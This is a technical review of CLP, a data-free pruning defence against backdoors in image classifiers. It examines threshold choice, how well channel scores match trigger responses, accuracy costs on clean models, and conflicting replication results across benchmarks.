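Zheng and colleagues used $u=3$ for CIFAR-10 and $u=5$ for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 images in 200 classes. They also varied $u$ from 0 to 10 on CIFAR-10, first for five attacks on ResNet-18 and then for BadNets on six networks. CLP prunes more channels as $u$ decreases, and in most of their plots attack success falls close to zero before clean accuracy starts to fall. The safe range for $u$ lies between these two drops, and when it is wide, the exact choice matters little.

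For the blended attack, any $u$ from 3 to 5 gave about the same result. The label-consistent attack had the narrowest range of acceptable values, though it still included $u=3$. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this attack raises its channels' scores less than the other attacks do. Masking could produce the same pattern if the attack raised the scores of more channels, and the curves don't show which explanation is right.

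In some plots, attack success jumps back to 100% as $u$ approaches 0. At $u=0$ the cut-off is the layer's mean, so CLP removes roughly half of the channels, although Zheng and colleagues attribute the jump to the removal of nearly all of them. Removing half is still enough to ruin the network, which may then assign every image to one class. In that case the attack success rate is 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so a low rate is only a good result if clean accuracy is also high.

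The best value of $u$ depends on the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but 9 did not work for the other networks, and Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4, which does well across architectures. At $u=9$, CLP can prune at most 47 of VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional channels, and none in its first two layers, which have 64 channels each. If pruning so few channels removes the backdoor, a few channels in the wider layers must have extreme scores. The VGG networks tolerated a wider range of $u$ than the ResNets did, as did the SENets, which learn to reweight their own channels.

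The range of $u$ that works also depends on how the network was trained. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels, by teaching it to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. The user then adds a small classifier that is trained with labels. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tests a range of values of $u$ on CIFAR-10 for both contrastive learning and ordinary training with labels. CLP worked for values between 1.8 and 6.5 with ordinary training, but only between 2.2 and 3.0 with contrastive learning. The default of 3 is at the top of the second range, and the value of 5 used for Tiny ImageNet is far above it.

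CLP may have no good setting against another contrastive attack. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) describes an attack that designs its trigger while simulating the victim's training, and tests it against CLP with $u$ from 0 to 5.5. Attack success stayed high for $u$ between 2 and 5.5, and at most of the settings that kept clean accuracy above 80%.

### Choosing without the curves

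These sweeps plot clean accuracy and attack success, and a defender without data can measure neither. Zheng and colleagues call the choice of threshold crucial but give no procedure for choosing it from the weights. They set aside 4% of the training images for validation, and they knew every trigger. CLP needs no data once $u$ is fixed, but the evidence that $u = 3$ is reasonable for CIFAR-10 came from data.

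Benchmark software makes it easy to choose $u$ with hindsight. The documentation of *defense.clp*, BackdoorBench's version of CLP, lists one setting for $u$ and three more for a range of values to try. The program loads triggered test images and reports accuracy and attack success for the chosen threshold and for the range. This is a sensible way to study CLP, but a researcher who reports the best result from the range has used the trigger to choose $u$. A user who doesn't have the trigger should expect a worse result.

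A defender with some clean images could choose $u$ without measuring attack success, by lowering it until accuracy starts to fall. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* proposes making this precise by measuring accuracy at many values of $u$, smoothing the curve and choosing its knee, the point where it bends most sharply. On the contrastive backdoor, this gave $u=2.4$, with 80.4% clean accuracy and 14.3% attack success. Pruning at this value lowered accuracy by about 5 points and left some of the backdoor in place.

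The knee method relies on attack success falling before accuracy does. That held in most of the sweeps by Zheng and colleagues, but a defender cannot tell from the accuracy curve whether it holds for a new model. Against the attack with the optimised trigger, a defender could prune to the knee and end up with an accurate model whose backdoor still works.

Without any images, the defender can see only the scores and the number of channels above each cut-off. If a few channels score far above the rest, that is a reason to put the cut-off in the gap. But there may be no gap, and ordinary channels can also have unusually high scores. The remaining option is to use a value of $u$ that worked on similar models. Knowing the architecture helps the defender find similar models, but the defender usually has to rely on the supplier's account of how the model was trained. Someone with a suitable public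 dataset could train and poison their own models of the same design and find $u$ on those. This still requires data, but at an earlier stage, and a platform might be able to do it once for many models.

### What pruning costs a model without a backdoor

CLP compares channels within a layer without testing whether the model has a backdoor, so it may find outliers in a clean model too, and deleting them can reduce accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this loss for CLP and a dozen other defences. For each poisoned model, they trained a twin with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poisoned images, then ran the same defence on both. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container. Most twins had ten poisoned training images and a few had one, because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. A twin counted as clean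 only if its attack success rate was below 5%.

Xu and colleagues added CLP and four other defences after the main comparison of eight, using the benchmark's standard settings. All the models were PreAct-ResNet18s, close relatives of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned models had a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives CLP's results for the seven attacks with valid twins. Four of these attacks are new here. LF and FTrojanNN hide the trigger in the image's spatial frequencies, Refool adds a reflection, and BPP reduces the number of colours.

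| Attack | Accuracy lost by the clean twin (points, 95% interval) | Accuracy lost by the poisoned model (points) | Backdoor removed in at least half of the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.74 ± 0.42 | 1.82 | No |
| Blended | 1.32 ± 0.83 | 1.19 | No |
| LF | 0.96 ± 0.39 | 1.85 | No |
| FTrojanNN | 0.73 ± 0.37 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Refool | 1.15 ± 0.82 | 0.78 | No |
| WaNet | 0.96 ± 0.34 | 2.34 | Yes |
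| BPP | 1.54 ± 1.77 | 1.41 | Yes |

CLP lowered the accuracy of the clean twins by between 0.73 and 1.54 points on average. The twins in the first five rows had almost the same training, so the differences between those rows are probably mostly chance. For Blended, Refool and BPP, the clean twins lost slightly more accuracy than the poisoned models did. Removing the backdoor therefore does not fully explain a poisoned model's loss of accuracy, and for four of the seven attacks CLP usually failed to remove it. Xu and colleagues do not subtract one loss from the other to isolate the effect of removing the backdoor, because the two models start from different accuracies, which may account for part of the difference.

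Other defences also harm clean models. On the BadNets twins, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 points, Fine-Pruning by 1.05 and ANP by 2.49. RNP was much less predictable. Across all the attacks, it left 23 of 60 twins within a point of their original accuracy but lowered the accuracy of others by as much as 74 points.

On the WaNet twins, by contrast, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.99 points while CLP lowered it by 0.96. Xu and colleagues traced the gain to the benchmark's settings. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, which improves the final model. BackdoorBench trains its WaNet models for 100 epochs (passes through the data) but schedules the first reduction in step size for epoch 100, so it never takes effect. These models are under-trained, and almost any further training improves them. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, fine-tuning lowered the twins'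 accuracy by 0.51 points. CLP does no training and cannot benefit in this way, so accuracy comparisons on the under-trained models are biased against it.

The same study shows how much hindsight in choosing a threshold can matter, though for ANP and not for CLP. BackdoorBench's ANP tries many thresholds and, among those that lower accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value, keeps the one with the lowest attack success on test images. Xu and colleagues instead pruned as much as the same accuracy limit allowed, a rule that a real defender could follow. ANP's accuracy loss on the BadNets twins rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned models, but in only 35 on clean twins. A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so the first rule follows random variation in attack success and often prunes very little. A data-free defender who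 uses CLP with a fixed $u$ avoids this bias, but cannot set a limit on lost accuracy.

For a defender who does not know which models have backdoors, the accuracy that clean models lose may matter most. Xu and colleagues calculate the expected loss as $(1-p)$ times the clean model's loss plus $p$ times the poisoned model's loss, where $p$ is the share of models that are poisoned. With CLP's BadNets figures and one poisoned model in a hundred, this is 0.75 points, almost all of it from clean models. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the BadNets twins by 0.74 points from 93.71%, which means about 12% more errors. A platform that ran CLP on every upload would impose that loss on ordinary users without knowing whether it had disabled the few backdoors.

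## Whether high-scoring channels are the ones the trigger excites

CLP assumes that a few channels carry the backdoor and that those channels have the highest scores in their layers. When CLP fails, the model may not have had a few channels that carried the backdoor, or it may have had them but their weights looked ordinary. Someone who knows the trigger can investigate by measuring how strongly each channel responds to it.

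### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues call this response the trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel $k$ of layer $l$,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\rVert_2$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is the part of the network that ends at the channel, $\mathcal D$ is a set of test images and $\delta(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. TAC is the Euclidean distance between the channel's feature maps for $x$ and $\delta(x)$, averaged over the images in $\mathcal D$.

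TAC measures the size of a response but not where in the map it occurs. The deepest feature maps of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 have 4×4 positions, and the length of the change is 2 whether the trigger changes all 16 values by 0.5 or a single value by 2. TAC uses the channel's output before ReLU, so it also counts some changes that never reach the next layer. For example, a change from −5 to −3 adds to TAC, although ReLU turns both values into zero.

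Computing TAC requires the trigger function $\delta$, which a defender does not know, so Zheng and colleagues use TAC only to study backdoors. They offer the UCLC as a substitute that a defender can compute.

### The correlation behind CLP

To justify the substitution, Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the all-to-one BadNets attack and plotted TAC against UCLC for the channels in each layer. They report a high correlation but give no coefficient. Some layers had a few channels with extremely high TAC, and most of these also had abnormally high UCLC.

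CLP deletes only the channels with the highest scores, so whether those channels also have the highest TAC matters more than the correlation across the whole layer. Suppose that in 99 of a layer's 100 channels, score and TAC are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, while the remaining channel lies 20 above the average of the others on both. The correlation is 0.8, and CLP at $u=3$ easily identifies and prunes that channel. Now suppose that score and TAC agree perfectly in the 99 channels, but the remaining one has an average score and a TAC 5 above the average of the others. The correlation rises to 0.89, but CLP leaves in place the only channel that responds unusually strongly to the trigger.

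The plot by Zheng and colleagues is closer to the first example, since most of the extreme channels are extreme on both measures. They do not state how many channels had a high UCLC but an ordinary TAC. CLP would delete those channels too, which would lower accuracy somewhat and have little effect on the backdoor.

Part of the correlation may also be unrelated to backdoors. Doubling a channel's batch-normalisation scale and shift doubles its score, but also doubles the difference between its outputs with and without the trigger, and so its TAC. Channels with large outputs will therefore tend to rank high on both measures, even if they respond no more to the trigger than to anything else. To test this, one could repeat the plot with a harmless patch of the same size, or divide both quantities by the spread of the channel's outputs on clean images. Zheng and colleagues report neither check.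 Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because CLP removed the BadNets backdoor with little loss of accuracy. If it had simply deleted the channels with the largest outputs, accuracy on the normal task should have fallen more.

The plot covers one model and an attack that suits the theory, since a nine-pixel patch needs a lot of amplification to change the output. Even for this attack, the result depends on how the model was trained. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* also uses a 3×3 BadNets trigger on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but with half the poisoning rate and a smaller learning rate, and there CLP left attack success at 49%. A single scatter plot can show that UCLC and TAC sometimes pick out the same channels, but not how often.

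### No clear line between the two kinds of channel

Dunnett and colleagues accept the correlation but suggest, based on the same plot, that pruning may not be the best strategy. They point out that most channels have a TAC above zero and that the channels do not form separate clusters for the backdoor and the normal task.

Most channels respond to the trigger, but this is weak evidence by itself, because almost every channel in any network will have a positive TAC. A patch changes the input of every first-layer filter that passes over it, and TAC averages lengths, which cannot cancel out. Comparing backdoored models with clean ones is more useful. Xu, Liu and colleagues plotted the TAC of 512 channels for a range of attacks and found much higher values in the backdoored models. Training on poisoned images evidently adds a response well beyond the ordinary effect of changing some pixels.

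The lack of two clusters is a more serious problem for a method that needs a cut-off. If TAC rises smoothly across channels, any cut-off might leave part of the backdoor in place or remove channels that the normal task needs. But pruning does not have to remove every responsive channel. A triggered image goes to the target class only if that class's score exceeds all the others, so deleting the strongest contributors to that score may be enough to restore the correct class. Whether it is enough depends on the model, and must be tested by deleting the channels and measuring the result, because a scatter plot cannot show it.

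### Pruning with the trigger in hand

Xu, Liu and colleagues did this using the real triggers. They calculated each channel's TAC, set the weights of every channel with a TAC above a threshold to zero, and measured clean accuracy and attack success at a range of thresholds. For all ten known attacks they tested this way, at least one threshold gave high accuracy and low attack success.

They found these thresholds by looking at the results, which no defender could do. This would be a serious flaw in a test of a defence, but it doesn't matter here because the question is whether a removable set of channels exists. Such a set exists for these ten attacks, even though most channels respond to the trigger to some degree.

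The same paper also provides evidence that CLP's score can miss such channels. Its main CIFAR-10 comparison covers twelve known attacks, and CLP left attack success at 49% or more on three of them: BadNets, Narcissus and Adap-blend, a version of the blended attack designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. Pruning by TAC worked on ten of the twelve attacks, so it must have worked on at least one of these three. For that attack, the channels existed but CLP did not delete enough of them.

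This kind of failure can occur because the score ranks the backdoor channels too low, or because it ranks them correctly but the cut-off is too high, as happens when several raised channels mask one another. On BadNets, CLP lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and still left half of the attack's success, so it seems to have deleted channels that the normal task needed while missing some that served the backdoor. A different cut-off would not fix that. On Narcissus and Adap-blend, clean accuracy fell by less than half a point, so CLP may have deleted very little, and either cause is possible. The UCLC ranks of the high-TAC channels would show which cause applies, but Xu, Liu and colleagues do not report them.

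The channels do not have to exist, either. Xu, Liu and colleagues also designed an attack of their own, Grond, which resets the channels with outlying UCLC values after every pass through the training data. The backdoor then spreads over many channels, and few stand out by their TAC. When they pruned this model by TAC, clean accuracy fell, so even a defender with the trigger could not separate the backdoor from the normal task by this method. (Another choice of channels might still work, since TAC ignores what later layers do with a channel's output.)

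Grond also offers some indirect support for CLP's premise. The attack suppresses channels according to their weights alone, and the model ends up with few channels that respond unusually strongly to the trigger, as one would expect if UCLC and TAC were linked during training. But Grond also uses a different kind of trigger, a faint pattern designed to resemble features of the target class, which may itself reduce the need for specialised channels.

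### Weight norms under ten attacks

Work on fine-tuning provides broader evidence for a link between weights and TAC. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) plotted TAC against the norm of each neuron's weights for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including both versions of BadNets, the blended attack, WaNet and two clean-label attacks. All the models were PreAct-ResNet18s with a poisoning rate of 5%. The paper describes weight norm and TAC as highly correlated but, again, gives no correlation coefficient.

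If the norm is the length of the full weight vector, it is closely related to CLP's score, because for a 3×3 filter it lies between one and three times the largest singular value of the reshaped filter. The plots therefore make it more plausible that the pattern Zheng and colleagues found extends beyond BadNets. But they don't solve the problem of scale, because a channel with larger weights will usually respond more to any change in the image.

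Zhu and colleagues use the link to explain why ordinary fine-tuning often fails. They fine-tuned a network with a blended backdoor on 5% of the clean training images for 100 epochs. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and most weight norms in the last convolutional layer hardly changed. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, were very small. They were also no larger for neurons with high TAC than for the others.

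Their method, FT-SAM, pushes the weights harder, and pushes large weights hardest. It solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal L(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the error on clean images, $w$ holds the $d$ weights, $\epsilon$ is a change to them and $\rho$ limits its size. At each step, the method looks for the change that would raise the error most, then updates the weights to reduce the error at that changed point. Because $T_w^{-1}$ divides each change by the size of its weight, a weight of 2 can move ten times as far as a weight of 0.2 for the same share of the budget. On the blended backdoor, FT-SAM lowered attack success to 4.91% and left clean accuracy at 92.44%, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Neurons with large norms changed the most.

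This success is consistent with the idea that backdoor neurons have large weights, but it tests that idea much less strictly than CLP does, because FT-SAM does not have to identify which neurons belong to the backdoor. If a harmless neuron has a large norm, FT-SAM disturbs it and the clean images help repair the damage, whereas CLP removes it permanently. A loose correlation may therefore be enough for FT-SAM but too weak for pruning. In the experiments by Xu, Liu and colleagues, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 24% or less on all twelve known attacks, including the three that CLP handled badly. The clean images probably account for much of this difference.

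### Estimating the response from clean images

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence against weight-based scores. It reports that existing scores for backdoor neurons, including CLP's, often agree poorly with TAC. It takes the top few percent of neurons by TAC and counts how many each method also ranks near the top. This count is more relevant to pruning than a correlation over a whole layer.

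This comparison differs from the one by Zheng and colleagues in that it covers only the layer just before the classifier and defines TAC as the average of the signed change, not of its length. A neuron that rises by 1 on half of the images and falls by 1 on the other half has a signed TAC of 0, but a TAC of 1 under the original definition. Both results can be right, since scores can correlate with TAC across a network even if the highest-scoring neurons in one layer are not those with the highest TAC.

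Iwahana and colleagues propose to estimate TAC in this layer from clean images, which in their experiments make up 5% of the training set. They reason that a trigger changes the image only slightly, so its effect on the layer should be small, but that the effect must still be large enough to send almost any image to the target class. For each class $k$, they therefore look for the smallest shift $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

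$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0\quad\text{for all images } i \text{ and classes } j\ne k$$

Here $\hat x_i$ holds the layer's values for image $i$, and $w_j$ holds the classifier's weights for class $j$. Only the image hardest to move matters for each rival class, so CIFAR-10 needs just nine constraints.

The target class should need an unusually short shift, because training on poisoned images moves its boundary closer to the other classes. In CIFAR-10 models with six different backdoors, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the mean for all ten classes. In a clean model, the shortest shift was only 1.48 standard deviations below the mean. The target class's shift closely resembled the true TAC and identified high-TAC neurons more reliably than the existing scores did.

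The solution always has the form $s_k=\sum_{j\ne k}\lambda_j(w_k-w_j)$ with non-negative $\lambda_j$. The estimate for a neuron is therefore a weighted sum of differences between its outgoing weights, and the clean images determine only the $\lambda_j$. CLP's score uses only a channel's incoming weights. At least in the last layer, the outgoing weights seem to contain information about the backdoor that CLP does not use.

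Even a good estimate of TAC did not make pruning reliable. Iwahana and colleagues used their estimate to prune CIFAR-10 models, with the same 20% pruning ratio as in their Fine-Pruning tests. Average attack success fell from 99.71% to 46.02%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.69%. Attack success after pruning ranged from 0.32% for the input-aware attack to 87.60% for LIRA, which learns to generate barely visible triggers. Fine-tuning with the estimate worked better. They trained the network to classify clean images correctly even with the target's shift added, which reduced average attack success to 2.43% and kept clean accuracy at 92.24%.

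These pruning results are compatible with those of Xu, Liu and colleagues, who used the true TAC and searched for a threshold that worked. Iwahana and colleagues used an estimate of TAC and a fixed pruning ratio, which may have been too low for some attacks and too high for others. Even with better scores, pruning could only delete a neuron, whereas fine-tuning can change how the classifier uses it. This is an advantage because many neurons in the last layer probably respond both to the trigger and to ordinary features of the target class.

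## Results on the attacks CLP was first tested on

In 2022, Zheng and colleagues reported that CLP removed almost every backdoor they tested it on. Researchers who later ran it against the same attacks got results ranging from equal success to complete failure.

### The 2022 results

Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks and pruned them using CLP at $u=3$. Average attack success fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. CLP did worst on the input-aware attack, where 9.88% of triggered images were still classified as the target class, compared with less than 3% for each of the other six attacks.

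CLP also worked against the all-to-all version of BadNets, even though that version's backdoor probably shares more channels with the normal task. Deleting the outlying channels cut the attack's success rate from 93.89% to 1.06% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

On Tiny ImageNet, with $u=5$, CLP reduced average attack success from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. These experiments included SSBA, which Zheng and colleagues could not run on CIFAR-10's small images. CLP reduced SSBA's success rate to 0.42% but lowered accuracy by 3 points, its largest loss on either dataset.

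Zheng and colleagues compared CLP with four methods that use clean images, giving those methods 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 36.07% after fine-tuning, 39.29% after Fine-Pruning and 18.23% after ANP. Neural attention distillation (NAD) came closest to CLP, with 4.30%. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. CLP therefore appeared to beat methods that had more information, though 500 images is a small number for fine-tuning.

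### Errors in the original tables

The 2022 tables contain several errors. In the CIFAR-10 results, NAD and ANP have identical figures for three attacks: 91.67% accuracy and 5.40% attack success on BadNets, 93.52% and 10.61% on the input-aware attack, and 94.12% and 0.51% on WaNet. Two methods are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places six times, so someone probably copied cells from one column to the other. ANP's attack success figures average 18.23%, as the table reports, but NAD's average 3.67%, not the reported 4.30%. This suggests that the wrong figures are NAD's, although NAD's accuracy figures do match their reported average.

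On Tiny ImageNet, the table lists NAD's average attack success as 62.13%, but NAD's seven figures average 45.57%. The table also lists 45.57 as the fall in NAD's attack success.

Zheng and colleagues also tested poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but the table's labels for 1% and 10% seem to be swapped. The main experiments used a rate of 10%, yet their results reappear almost unchanged in the row for 1%. According to the text, the worst result was about 10% attack success, for the label-consistent attack with 1% poisoning, but the matching figure of 10.04% is in the row for 10%. Before pruning, the blended attack also succeeds less often in the row for 10% (83.63%) than in the row for 1% (100%), although more poisoned images should strengthen a backdoor. These errors appear in both the conference paper and the preprint.

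CLP's own averages are consistent with its individual results. Across the three poisoning rates and five attacks, the attack success rate after CLP was never above 10.04%, whichever way round the labels go. The errors make the comparison with NAD unreliable, but they do not explain why later researchers found CLP so much weaker.

### Later tests of the same attacks

In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used CLP as the data-free baseline for their own method, OTBR, which merges a backdoored network with a pruned copy of itself. They used BackdoorBench's default settings, with a 10% poisoning rate and a PreAct-ResNet18. A year later, Xu, Liu and colleagues tested CLP on a ResNet-18, as in the original experiments. They used the original CLP code with its default settings and a 5% poisoning rate.

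The table shows each attack's success rate, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 after CLP in the three studies. A dash means the study did not test the attack.

| Attack | Zheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (all-to-one) | 1.38 | 77.50 | 49.02 |
| Blended | 1.90 | 99.74 | 0.54 |
| WaNet | 0.56 | 78.42 | 2.12 |
| Input-aware | 9.88 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| Trojan | 2.06 | 100.00 | – |
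| Label-consistent | 2.84 | – | 0.38 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues largely confirmed the original results. CLP removed four of the five backdoors that both studies tested, failing only on BadNets. However, pruning lowered accuracy more than it had in 2022. The drop was 4.1 points for the blended backdoor, compared with 0.1 originally, and 3.4 points for the label-consistent backdoor, compared with 1.3.

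Lin and colleagues found almost the opposite, with CLP succeeding in 2 of 16 cases. They counted a defence as successful if it brought attack success below 20% and lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. The next table gives the remaining attack success in each case, with the accuracy loss in points in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 77.50 (1.26) | 100.00 (0.29) | 81.95 (1.82) |
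| Blended | 99.74 (2.15) | – | – |
| Input-aware | 2.17 (0.37) | 99.58 (−0.30) | 99.81 (0.02) |
| LF | 99.18 (0.35) | – | – |
| SSBA | 68.13 (1.50) | 97.65 (0.05) | 97.52 (3.67) |
| Trojan | 100.00 (0.44) | 8.39 (0.03) | – |
| WaNet | 78.42 (9.34) | 98.50 (0.57) | 83.49 (38.14) |
| Average attack success | 75.02 | 80.82 | 90.69 |

CLP worked as intended in two cases. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut the Trojan attack's success rate from 99.98% to 8.39% and lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points. A few channels whose scores stood out must have carried that backdoor. But on CIFAR-10, the same attack still succeeded on every triggered image after pruning. CLP cleanly removed the input-aware backdoor on CIFAR-10 but did not remove it on the other two datasets. The type of attack therefore doesn't reliably predict whether CLP will work.

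Methods that used clean images also struggled on this benchmark, although Lin and colleagues gave most of them 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. ANP succeeded in 10 of the 16 cases, NAD in 9, Fine-Pruning in 8 and RNP in 7. Fine-Pruning left an average attack success rate of 58.74% on CIFAR-10, worse than the 39.29% Zheng and colleagues reported with a fifth as many images. So part of the gap between the studies comes from backdoors that were harder for any method to remove. But CLP's results worsened much more than the others', from the best average in 2022 to the worst here.

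Xu, Liu and colleagues also ran tests on two more datasets. GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs, and they used it with the same ResNet-18 design. ImageNet200 has 200 classes drawn at random from ImageNet, with images of 224×224 pixels. The table again gives the remaining attack success in per cent, with the accuracy lost in brackets.

| Attack | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | ImageNet200, InceptionNeXt-Small |
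|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 (0.81) | 64.86 (9.91) |
| Blended | 0.00 (2.71) | 23.38 (0.68) |
| WaNet | 18.14 (8.55) | 99.78 (4.06) |
| Input-aware | 14.63 (1.00) | 84.49 (2.77) |

On the traffic signs, CLP removed the BadNets backdoor almost completely, though it had left half of that attack's success on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network. It did much worse on ImageNet200, where Xu, Liu and colleagues also used a newer architecture, InceptionNeXt, and a different optimiser, AdamW. The results therefore do not show whether larger images, more classes, the network or the optimiser caused the failures. They are still a reason not to use CLP's default setting on a modern network without further checks.

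The *TARE* study also used PreAct-ResNet18s and BackdoorBench's settings. CLP again usually failed on BadNets, Blended and LF, but it removed WaNet from at least half of the models. Variation between training runs may partly explain why Lin and colleagues got a different result on WaNet, since they report only one figure per attack, with no spread across runs.

### A survey of 288 attack scenarios

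Dunnett and colleagues ran the largest test of CLP. They tested 16 repair methods in 288 scenarios, which combined eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning rates, for a total of 122,236 runs. They gave methods that use clean images 2, 10 or 100 per class, and repeated each setting with ten different samples of images. These variations do not apply to CLP because it uses no images.

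CLP worked in more than half of the scenarios, so the median attack success after pruning was low, but CLP failed badly in many of the rest. Its median loss of accuracy was close to Fine-Pruning's, but its losses varied much more. None of the newer pruning methods improved on the median performance of Fine-Pruning, which dates from 2018, although CLP, ANP and two others came close. CLP's advantage over Fine-Pruning is therefore that it needs no data.

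Both studies used BackdoorBench, but differences in their settings may explain why the survey's median is low while CLP succeeded in only 2 of 16 cases in the experiments of Lin and colleagues. All 16 cases used PreAct-ResNet18, which accounts for only a quarter of the survey's scenarios. The survey also includes poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, at which some backdoors are weaker even before pruning, so a low attack success afterwards is less of an achievement. In a separate test by Lin and colleagues, BadNets on CIFAR-10 had an attack success of 95.03% with 10% poisoning but only 74.73% with 1%, before any defence.

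Dunnett and colleagues also measured recovery accuracy, the share of triggered test images that the repaired model assigns to their true class. Attack success and recovery accuracy add up to at most 100%, and can add up to much less, because the model may assign a triggered image to a class that is neither its true class nor the attacker's target. For example, a repaired traffic-sign classifier may no longer read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit, as the attacker intended, but still misread it as a yield sign.

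To compare models with different starting accuracies, the survey uses the recovery difference ratio:

$$\mathrm{RDR}=\frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{RA}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}$ is clean accuracy before the repair and $\mathrm{RA}_{\text{after}}$ is recovery accuracy after it. For example, a model with 94% clean accuracy might, after pruning, classify 70% of triggered images correctly and send 2% to the target class. The ratio is then 0.26 despite the low attack success rate of 2%, because the model still misclassifies many images that it would recognise without the trigger.

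Most methods in the survey recovered the true classes poorly, often worse than their attack success and loss of accuracy would suggest. Even FT-SAM and SAU, the two fine-tuning methods that reduced attack success most reliably, recovered the true classes inconsistently. For most methods, recovery also worsened as the number of classes grew, but CLP did not follow this pattern.

Poor recovery has at least two possible causes. Pruning may remove the strongest push towards the target class but leave other channels that the trigger disturbs. The trigger may also hide part of the image, which would cause more mistakes even in a network that never had a backdoor. This matters little for a nine-pixel patch but could matter for a picture blended across the whole image. Comparing a repaired model with a clean one on the same triggered images would separate the two causes. Of the methods that Dunnett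 and colleagues surveyed, only SAU had its recovery reported in its original paper, so the 2022 results for CLP do not show how well it recovers.

### Why the results differ

The clearest evidence points to the network's architecture. Lin and colleagues also tested two of the attacks on a plain ResNet-18 and two on VGG19-BN, a deeper relative of VGG-16. After CLP, BadNets on CIFAR-10 succeeded 9.02% of the time on the ResNet-18 and 77.50% on the PreAct-ResNet18, compared with around 95% on both without a defense. LF succeeded 14.61% of the time after CLP on VGG19-BN and 99.18% on the PreAct-ResNet18. Each comparison used the same benchmark, dataset and attack, so the architecture probably accounts for much of the difference, although each figure may reflect only one trained model.

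PreAct-ResNet18 differs from ResNet-18 mainly in where it applies batch normalisation. In a standard ResNet block, batch normalisation directly follows each convolution, and the block then adds the result to the skip connection. A pre-activation block puts batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. The first convolution's output still goes straight into batch normalisation, but the block adds the second convolution's output to the skip connection before any further normalisation.

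CLP merges each convolution with the batch normalisation directly after it. This is not possible for the second convolution of a pre-activation block, because the skip connection is added before the next normalisation. Suppose the convolution's output on one channel has a variance of 1 and the skip connection adds an unrelated signal with a variance of 3, so the next normalisation stores a variance of 4 and divides by 2. On another channel with the same filter, the skip connection adds nothing, so the stored variance is 1. If CLP takes its multiplier from that normalisation, the second channel's score is twice the first's, even though the two filters are equally sensitive. This could affect 8 of the 16 main convolutions in PreAct-ResNet18. Pairing a convolution with the normalisation before it would be a worse mistake, because those statistics describe the convolution's input channels.

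The faulty pairing is only a hypothesis for the poor results. BackdoorBench's documentation lists the steps of its CLP program but gives no rule for matching convolutions with normalisation steps, and Lin and colleagues do not discuss the matter. The hypothesis also cannot explain all the results. CLP removed the input-aware backdoor from a PreAct-ResNet18, so its scores on that network still contain useful information. On VGG19-BN, where normalisation directly follows each convolution, CLP left 99.70% of the Trojan attack's success. A direct test would compute the scores on the same stored models under several layer pairings and compare which channels CLP deletes.

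A badly chosen cut-off $u$ may explain some failures. Lin and colleagues do not state the value they used for CLP. In all five of their Tiny ImageNet cases, accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points, and in four, attack success hardly changed either. CLP may have deleted very few channels there, and a lower $u$ might have removed more of the backdoor. The same could be true of LF and Trojan on CIFAR-10, where CLP lowered accuracy less than it did for most clean models in the *TARE* study.

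A lower $u$ would not fix the WaNet results. On CIFAR-100, CLP lowered accuracy from 64.04% to 25.90% and still left 83.49% attack success, because it deleted many channels that the normal task needed before it reached enough of those that carried the backdoor. The original experiments used one fixed $u$ for each dataset, and it worked for all seven attacks. A fixed threshold can therefore work, but 3 or 5 may be the wrong value for networks trained in other ways.

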